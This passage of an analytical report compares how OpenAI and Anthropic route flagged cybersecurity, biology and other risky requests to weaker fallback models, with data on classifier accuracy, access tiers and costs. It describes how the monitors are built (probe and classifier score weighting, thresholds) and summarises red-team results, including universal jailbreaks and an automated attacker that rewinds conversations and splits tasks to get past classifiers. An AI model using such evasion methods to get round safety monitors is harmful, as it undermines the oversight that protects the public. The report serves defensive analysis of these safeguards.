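OpenAI said it made the change to "maximize choice", since these users could still select the reasoning model themselves. Gizmodo saw it as a way to cut costs. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) adds that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, and that daily use of ChatGPT had suffered because people preferred speed to better answers. These explanations are compatible, because reasoning models are slower and more expensive to run. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking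 at two settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, which also suggests that speed mattered.

Paid users kept automatic switching for longer and could turn it off. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the fast model could still pass complex tasks to the reasoning model, sometimes with no visible sign when the reasoning was brief. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended this automatic switching for the Plus and Pro plans too, but said ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

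The help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this in October. A later version of the page, updated for GPT-6.2, omits the whole paragraph on automatic switching, which is weak evidence that the practice ended. So on the Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI has dropped the switching meant to improve answers but, as far as its public notes show, kept the switching for safety. The notes don't specify which conversations trigger it or which model receives them.

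### How much of this applies to jailbreaks

Most people in distress have no reason to hide it from the router, though some may learn to avoid words that switch them away from a favourite model. Attackers have a strong incentive to disguise their requests, so even a very good detection rate for distress would be a poor guide to *d*, the share of harmful requests detected, when attackers adapt. An opt-out would also defeat the purpose of a jailbreak defence, because attackers would use it.

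The choice of receiving model also affects how well routing defends against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's launch tests with known jailbreaks, GPT-4o answered 1.9% to 6.3% of requests unsafely, depending on the subject, about as often as GPT-5's fast model did. Moving these requests to GPT-5-thinking would have cut unsafe answers by 87% to 98%, while moving them to the fast model would have made almost no difference.

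OpenAI's claim that the fast model had caught up by October applies only to conversations about distress. Making the same change to a router meant to stop jailbreaks could have removed most of that router's benefit.

ChatGPT may also have had a router that detected misuse. The Decoder reported that users had found another model, labelled "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which appeared to answer requests for help with possibly illegal activities. The Decoder's report doesn't include measurements of how well this routing worked.

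Danger that builds up slowly is a problem for both uses of routing. A person's intentions may become clear only over many messages, and an attacker may deliberately spread a task across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy that gives the answering model more context instead of choosing a different model. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

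In tests across several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others, but it doesn't give the underlying rates. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes that could affect how ChatGPT treated a user in later chats. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

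OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. These methods could make it harder to split a dangerous task across chats, though probably not across accounts.

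## OpenAI's Codex: sending suspicious cybersecurity work to an older model

OpenAI also uses routing to guard against misuse, mainly in Codex, where an AI agent reads a user's files, writes software and runs commands. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for Codex, on 5 February 2026, it began sending suspicious cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2, a model from two months earlier.

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report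 on the model, says the company had no definitive evidence of High capability but couldn't rule it out, because this was the first model to pass its thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests.

Refusing all suspicious requests would have blocked a lot of honest work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning to break in. Rerouting lets the programmer keep working, though with a weaker model.

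### From refusal training to identity checks

GPT-5.3-Codex's first layer of protection is its training. It helps fully with low-risk dual-use requests and refuses harmful actions such as stealing passwords. For high-risk dual-use requests, such as large-scale scanning for weaknesses, it gives as much help as it can without the most dangerous details.

A monitor then checks prompts, responses and the agent's use of tools. A fast classifier, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of text about cybersecurity, passes the text it flags to a reasoning model that judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

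| Text checked | Dangerous examples caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

In these examples, nearly two-thirds of the flagged prompts and three-quarters of the flagged responses were less dangerous than the monitor judged. The rates on ordinary traffic could be quite different. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content even though this meant more false positives, and acknowledges that this will sometimes block low-risk work.

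OpenAI can send flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, and the flags also count against the user's account. Automated systems, and in some high-risk cases human reviewers, look for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

The last layer, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets people who often do high-risk but legitimate work keep using the strong model by verifying their identity. Companies can apply for a whole team. OpenAI still monitors verified users and can withdraw their access.

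Outside testers found many ways past the monitor. In 1,375 hours, they produced six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 confirmed cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak that fits in a single message. With up to 200 attempts at each request, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests.

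Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that a system that can't stop one fixed prompt is far from stopping customised attacks with several steps. OpenAI's answer is that it still monitors accounts after a jailbreak succeeds. This is reasonable, since someone who makes 200 attempts at a prohibited request leaves a conspicuous record. But the system card gives no results for this monitoring, so it is unclear how many such attackers OpenAI would catch, or how soon.

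### How much weaker was GPT-5.2?

Rerouting reduces harm only if GPT-5.2 is clearly worse at attacks or refuses more of them. The system card compares GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2-thinking, the closest match to the fallback model. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model must break into a simulated network and passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. The security company Irregular ran the other tests below.

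| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range, published pass rate | 80% | 47% |
| Cyber Range, the 11 scenarios with results for both models | 91% | 64% |
| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 53% |

The published Cyber Range figures overstate the gap between the two models. OpenAI gives no result for GPT-5.2-thinking on four of the 15 scenarios, but the model's 47% pass rate (7 out of 15) counts those four as failures. On the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2-thinking passed seven.

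In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-thinking, the supposedly weaker model, did as well as GPT-5.3-Codex or better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and used its own software for GPT-5.2-thinking. Still, the results give little reason to think GPT-5.2 was much worse at individual attack skills.

OpenAI thought the important difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex was in long operations. The two models did equally well in hacking competitions and scored similarly on a test of real flaws in web applications (90% and 87%), but OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to rate as High. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI had seen reliably keep control of a simulated break-in over an unstable connection. However, it solved none of the challenges in another of Irregular's tests, which involved planning and carrying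 out attacks in several stages.

In the formula for expected harm, *W* was therefore probably close to *S* for a single exploit and somewhat lower for a long campaign. GPT-5.2-thinking also followed OpenAI's cybersecurity rules slightly more often than GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have raised *r* a little. The evidence supports a modest reduction in harm from rerouting at launch. The gap presumably widened as OpenAI released stronger models. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users, that by April Codex was also moving requests from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.2. With a wider gap, rerouting reduces harm more, but users also lose more capability when their harmless requests are rerouted by mistake.

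### Judging a request or judging an account

At launch, OpenAI often applied its safety checks to whole accounts. A user whose account had triggered them could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for work unrelated to security, and could regain it by joining Trusted Access.

Judging accounts helps against an attacker who splits a campaign into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI lists this tactic as an under-studied risk, and argues that the most serious cyber threats are best assessed as whole operations rather than single actions. Rerouting the whole account also limits the attacker more than rerouting a few requests, which would let the stronger model do most of the campaign. GPT-5.2 seems to be furthest behind that model on long operations. But OpenAI admits that banned users may return under new identities.

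Account-level checks heavily burden people whose normal work looks suspicious. Suppose an ordinary developer and a security engineer each send 1,000 harmless requests a week, and the service restricts an account after three flags in a week. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the developer's requests and 1% of the engineer's, the developer will average one flag a week and the engineer ten, so the engineer is much more likely to be restricted.

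| User (invented figures) | Requests rerouted if judged one at a time | Chance that the whole account loses the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developer | about 1 | 8% |
| Security engineer | about 10 | 99.7% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster. A developer who spends a week on a login system will send many similar requests, so that developer's risk could be well above 8%.

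OpenAI said in February that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases because joining Trusted Access "may not be a good fit for everyone". When OpenAI flagged an account by mistake, the user had to verify their identity or use an older model, whereas a mistake about one request affects only that request.

### False alarms and unannounced switches

OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but published no figure for how often they were wrong. The known cases come from users' complaints. Vaughan collected reports from Codex's public bug tracker. One user was flagged while reorganising a user interface, and another while optimising a machine-learning model for a competition. OpenAI staff told the first user that the report would help them tune the classifier. Code that handles logins, cookies or network protocols was a common trigger.

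Some of the February flags came from a software bug that led OpenAI to wrongly treat users as possible cyber abusers. The company appears to have fixed the bug, and most affected users didn't need to do anything to keep GPT-5.3-Codex.

Users could not always tell that a switch had happened. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a subscriber reported that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. They turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The problem later came back even though the subscriber had verified their identity. It is unclear from the post whether a fault or the classifier caused it.

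OpenAI had added a notice of the switch to a test version of Codex's command-line program and was extending it to its other Codex products. The API, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models, also records which model responded. A notice matters more when writing code than in a casual chat, because a programmer who doesn't know about the switch may blame their own instructions for worse code, or trust the code as much as before.

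However, users can't learn from a notice what they did to trigger the flag. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a paying customer complained that OpenAI hadn't named any specific activity in its warning. OpenAI has some reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would also show attackers what to change.

### What happened to rerouting

By June 2026, OpenAI described a different approach for GPT-5.6. Codex held back a suspicious response while an automated system ran an extra check, then continued the response if it passed and withheld it if it didn't. Users could choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model exempt from these checks, but Codex would "not silently switch models" through this control. Luna is the smallest model in a range that goes up through Terra and Sol to Astra, according to OpenAI's Ted Sanders,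 quoted in Willison (2026).

Account history still affected how closely OpenAI checked a request. After a user had sent many potentially risky requests, the extra checks could apply to everything they sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. But whether the user got an answer now depended on the content of the request. An honest user flagged by mistake could wait longer but still get the strong model's answer, provided the second check was accurate.

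Published accounts of rerouting after that don't fully agree. In July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* mentioned only delays and withheld content, and no longer offered the retry. That month, Vaughan (2026) wrote that Codex still sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2, though he may have been relying on OpenAI's older documentation. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.2 from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, as users discussed on its forum, but it may have kept the model running as a fallback.

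OpenAI's troubleshooting guide from November 2026, which covers GPT-6.2, is the best evidence that some rerouting continues. It warns that safety systems may "block, slow, or reroute" a request, and that users may see a message about a fallback model. The guide doesn't name that model or explain when the systems reroute a request instead of blocking it. Rerouting therefore seems to have become one of several responses, and probably a less important one than in February.

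OpenAI's help pages give no reason for the change. One likely reason is that an extra check is more precise than a downgrade. It delays an honest user, while an attacker whose response fails the check gets no answer instead of one from GPT-5.2. Wrongful downgrades would also have become harder to justify as the gap between new models and GPT-5.2 grew.

The API relies more on errors and loss of access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an account with too much suspicious activity can temporarily lose access to models rated High or above, after which its requests to them return an error. Users can appeal if they want access back before a seven-day period ends.

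One customer's behaviour can therefore cut off a whole company. To avoid this, a business building an app on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can restrict one person after human review and warnings. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from organisations whose data it doesn't retain. It doesn't say why, but it presumably has less history to review for these customers.

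### Choosing safeguards by who is asking

Trusted Access began mainly as a way for users to keep access to the ordinary model, and OpenAI has since expanded it to give verified users more permissive models. In April 2026 it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was trained to refuse legitimate security work less often, and in May it announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's own tests, far more than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol.

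By November, OpenAI had two levels of trusted access under the name Daybreak. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red is for organisations that test systems with authorised attacks.

| Model | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
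| GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above High. The exceptions in the second row are Blue users in organisations that also have Red approval.

This system uses evidence that a classifier can't get from the prompt. A request to exploit a flaw may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or a hired tester, but only the tester can show that they work for a security company with permission to attack the system. The access rules also exclude some honest people. Individuals can't normally apply for Red. To get Blue, they need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak. An independent researcher may therefore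 have no way to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2.

Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a fault in its checks, apologised, and asked them to apply again. Approved users must turn Daybreak on before sending a request, and OpenAI may still block, slow or reroute requests that look too dangerous.

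## Claude Fable 5: handing flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic used downward routing to release a model it considered too dangerous to offer without extra safeguards. Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The difference is a set of classifiers around Fable. Anthropic said that, at launch, requests the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release Fable sooner, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

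### From the flag to the second answer

For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the same two-stage check that Cunningham and colleagues used, in which a probe screens all traffic and a separate classifier checks anything suspicious. Because the probe needs Fable's activations, Fable must start processing a request before the probe can flag it.

Anthropic's documents describe some blocks that happen partway through Fable's answer, but some press accounts could give the impression that flagged prompts never reach Fable. *Behold Mythos!* describes prompts passing through classifiers that flag certain topics, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes guardrails that prevent Fable from responding, with Opus 4.8 answering instead. That fits a block before the answer begins.

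In long tasks, the block can come even later. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build attacks on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. Fable had therefore usually done some work before the block, though not necessarily anything dangerous. Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on offensive tasks in the launch tests, which blocked flagged responses and involved no attempts to evade the classifiers.

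In Claude's apps, the service reruns the blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Anthropic warns that changing it back may trigger another switch, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation that Fable reads. Editing the earlier message often helps. If a file or search result caused the flag, the user may have to work out which one.

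If a developer has turned on fallback, sticky routing keeps the conversation on the fallback model. The service recognises the conversation by storing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, instead of the text. When several AI agents share a task, only the agent that triggered the block moves to Opus, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026).

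Fable also has classifiers for work on building the most advanced language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. At launch, Anthropic did not show users when these classifiers acted. Within days, it changed them to switch visibly to Opus. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because attackers can probe them, so they have to be more robust. It called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff".

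### Written rules and staged screening

Fable's cybersecurity classifiers use a design Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. For example, the rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on them.

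For Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic altered a collection of harmful exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, then added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by AI agents, because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

The first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic, but also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues then compared their version of that design with three newer ones. All four guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

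| Design | Computation compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

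The last design uses by far the least compute. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to be sure of the exact ranking. It refused slightly more live queries than the two designs above it.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe that reads every layer of a large model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

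Training a probe to work during an answer is harder. The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score each part as the model writes it. If an exchange starts innocently and ends with a recipe for a weapon, simple training would lead the probe to flag the innocent start too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore based the training mostly on the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag.

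When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose that higher scores mean more danger and the system blocks anything above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. The classifier can overrule the probe, but only if it is confident enough. (The scores and the threshold are invented, and the weights come from the system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Fable's may differ.)

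Combining the probe with a separate classifier works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. In the tests, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. The probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is another reason to have a second stage.

The 0.05% refusal rate from the trial on Sonnet 4.5 can't be used to estimate how often Fable switches, because those classifiers covered only weapons capable of mass casualties. Fable's figure of less than 5% is also a share of sessions, which can contain many queries. If a session had 20 queries and flags fell at random, a 5% rate would mean that the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of queries, about five times the rate in the trial. Much of any such difference would arise because Fable's classifiers cover more topics and are set more cautiously.

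### The safety margin and four kinds of cybersecurity work

The classifier's threshold sets the width of the safety margin. If a classifier blocked only requests with at least a 50% estimated chance of being harmful, it would let through a disguised attack that scored 30%. Lowering the threshold to 20% would block that attack, but it would also block every harmless request that scored between 20% and 50%, and these requests make up the margin. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

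To decide what should fall on each side, the company divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
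| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with occasional false positives |

The prohibited category covers some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software to test whether the software works. Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers much more than they help defenders. For high-risk dual use, the company says that whether the work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't determine from the request.

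The line between high-risk and low-risk work also moves over time. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk work while only Fable can do it, but as low-risk work once widely available models can do it too. This is the same idea as measuring uplift, and it means Anthropic has to keep updating its classifiers as other companies' models improve.

Anthropic has changed the boundary several times. When it restored Fable 5 after a dispute over a bypass that Amazon had reported, it added a classifier that flagged routine coding more often. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searching compiled programs for them, which is more typical of attackers because they usually lack the source code.

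According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model has a wider safety margin because it is better at cyberattacks, yet it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. This is possible if the classifiers have become more accurate or the policy allows more, and both changes seem to have happened. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

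### Which model takes over

At launch, every flagged request that had a fallback went to Opus 4.8. By late 2026, the destination depended on the topic and the model the user had chosen. The table combines the rules for Fable with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Topic of the flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
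| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Building advanced language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 can take over a biology request from Fable 5, but a request to write an exploit makes Opus 5 itself switch to Opus 4.8. In a test with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Sending exploit requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would therefore give attackers much more help than sending them to Opus 4.8. In biology, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks Anthropic was most worried about. Opus 5.5 was better at biology than Opus 5, so it got classifiers similar to Fable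 5's.

The difference between the strong model and the fallback model varies widely, even within cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which shows what Fable could do without its safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, share of steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a new flaw and gaining control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
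| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

If harm is proportional to these success rates, *W* is about a tenth of *S* for Firefox exploits but 93% of *S* for reproducing known flaws. Switching to Opus 4.8 is therefore a strong defence against Firefox exploits but does very little to prevent the reproduction of known flaws. Where exploit writing is the danger, Anthropic's fallback model offers much more protection than OpenAI's did at the launch of its Codex safeguards, when the fallback did as well as the main model in several tests of attack skills.

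Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently in its tests, so it didn't publish separate capability results for Fable. But if Fable works for 27 turns before a flag, Opus may inherit useful notes or code from the conversation and could do better than it would alone. Anthropic could check this by testing the whole system, including the switch, and comparing the results with those of Opus 4.8 alone.

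Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough, so at launch it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 could predict better than specialised models how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. An update in August narrowed the rules.

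Anthropic is worried about speeding up work on advanced language models by competitors whose systems may lack comparable safeguards. The classifiers are meant to affect only a few kinds of work, and most AI research should not trigger them.

Anthropic now blocks suspected attempts to extract the model's reasoning on Fable, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, rather than passing them to a weaker model. Models such as Claude write out private reasoning before they answer, and a competitor could use it to train its own model, a practice called distillation. At launch, requests suspected of this also went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, but a likely one is that a slightly weaker model's reasoning is still valuable training material, so fallback would prevent little of the harm. Users can still ask why Claude did something or have it explain an answer.

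### Automatic in the apps, optional for developers

Claude's apps switch models by default. If a user turns this off, the conversation pauses after a block, and the user can then edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works the same way.

In the API, a flagged request ends in a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. In the simplest arrangement, Anthropic's servers choose the recommended model for each topic. Developers can also choose the fallback models, but only from a permitted list, which for Fable 5 and 5.1 contains Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

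The fallback is easy to set up wrong because developers can't turn it on for a whole account and have to include the instructions in every request. A program may include them when a user first asks a question but leave them out when the user presses "retry". Anthropic also warns that a refusal arrives as a normal response rather than an error, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The refusal stands if the fallback model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit.

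These failures make the service less useful but not less safe, because a user whose request is flagged gets a refusal instead of an answer from Opus.

### Paying for a second run

A switch can cost money in two ways. The developer may have to pay for Fable's blocked attempt as well as the answer from Opus, and Opus has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

A service normally avoids reprocessing a long conversation by keeping a prompt cache, a stored form of the text the model has already read. Each model needs its own cache, so Opus can't use Fable's. Under the prices in Bricken and colleagues' guide, writing text to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, while reading from a cache costs a tenth of the ordinary price. Handing Opus a 100,000-token conversation would therefore cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if Opus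 already had the conversation in its cache.

Anthropic usually refunds this difference, and does so automatically when its servers handle the fallback. Developers who write their own fallback code can claim the refund with a token that comes with the refusal, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. They must claim it within five minutes and keep the parts of the request that shape the prompt the same.

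The refund doesn't apply if Fable had already started to answer before the block. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a request blocked after 2,000 output tokens would cost 10 cents plus the price of the input. These charges could become expensive for an agent that triggers many late blocks.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. It now charges for them if they concern biology, advanced language models or attempts to extract reasoning, but not cybersecurity. It says it charges in the areas where its false-positive rates are lowest. This implies that false positives are more common in cybersecurity, so charging there would penalise honest users more often.

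### Verified users and stored data

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives some verified users models with fewer restrictions. Its Cyber Verification Program began with Opus models, and its Life Sciences Verification Program covers internal research and development. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

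Verifying a user for one field need not remove the safeguards in another. The original plan for biology was to give researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry classifiers but with its cybersecurity ones. Keeping the other safeguards limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person or someone steals an approved account.

Anthropic has also built a product that restricts what the model can be used for rather than who can use it. Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. In September it ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to all customers on the Claude Enterprise plan. They could benefit from the stronger model's skill at finding flaws without getting open access to it.

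Anthropic also announced that it would keep all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It said it would use the data to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. It promised to log all human access to the data, to delete almost all of it after 30 days and not to train models on it.

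Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that consumer plans already had a retention period, so the change mainly affected businesses. A company that can't let a supplier store its data may have to use a weaker model even if it never asks a dangerous question. Opus 5, for example, can still run without retaining data.

### How well the safeguards held at launch

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be unbreakable. It said it wanted them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and wanted any remaining jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

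The company announced that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses. Nearly all of that effort went into a public competition to attack a different model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private competition on Fable itself received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

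Both competitions also had limits that made attacks harder. Participants couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges these limits. The results are good evidence that a person typing into a chat window would struggle, but weaker evidence that a well-equipped attacker would.

Anthropic removed some of those limits in an internal test. It used a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training as an automated attacker and gave it up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short offensive task. After a block, the attacker could rewind the conversation or start again, and it could split the task into smaller pieces. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

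That is a large improvement, but many of the tasks were simple enough for older models to do. Someone who can't get Fable to encrypt files on a remote server can try Opus 4.8, against which the same automated attacker usually succeeded. For tasks like these, the harm the public can do with Claude depends mostly on Opus's safeguards. Fable's classifiers matter most for difficult work that Opus can't do. Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

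Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers could create new attacks, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests in other defences.

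After about two more days, the institute's testers could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and they were still working on the attack when Anthropic launched the model. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short test and that the time needed was not a fair measure of Fable's strength relative to other models.

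Other testers mostly attacked Opus 4.8 running with safeguards similar to Fable's. Trajectory Labs found a way to make the model exploit a Firefox vulnerability, but needed five days to adapt the method from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed. The testing company ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but the company could not complete any of the assigned tasks.

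### Later tests, and attacks that use two models

Fable 5.1 resisted an updated version of the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information for two of them, both dual-use. In 24 tests with vulnerable code, Gray Swan got Fable to identify flaws and sometimes demonstrate them, which the new rules allow, but never to write a working exploit. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

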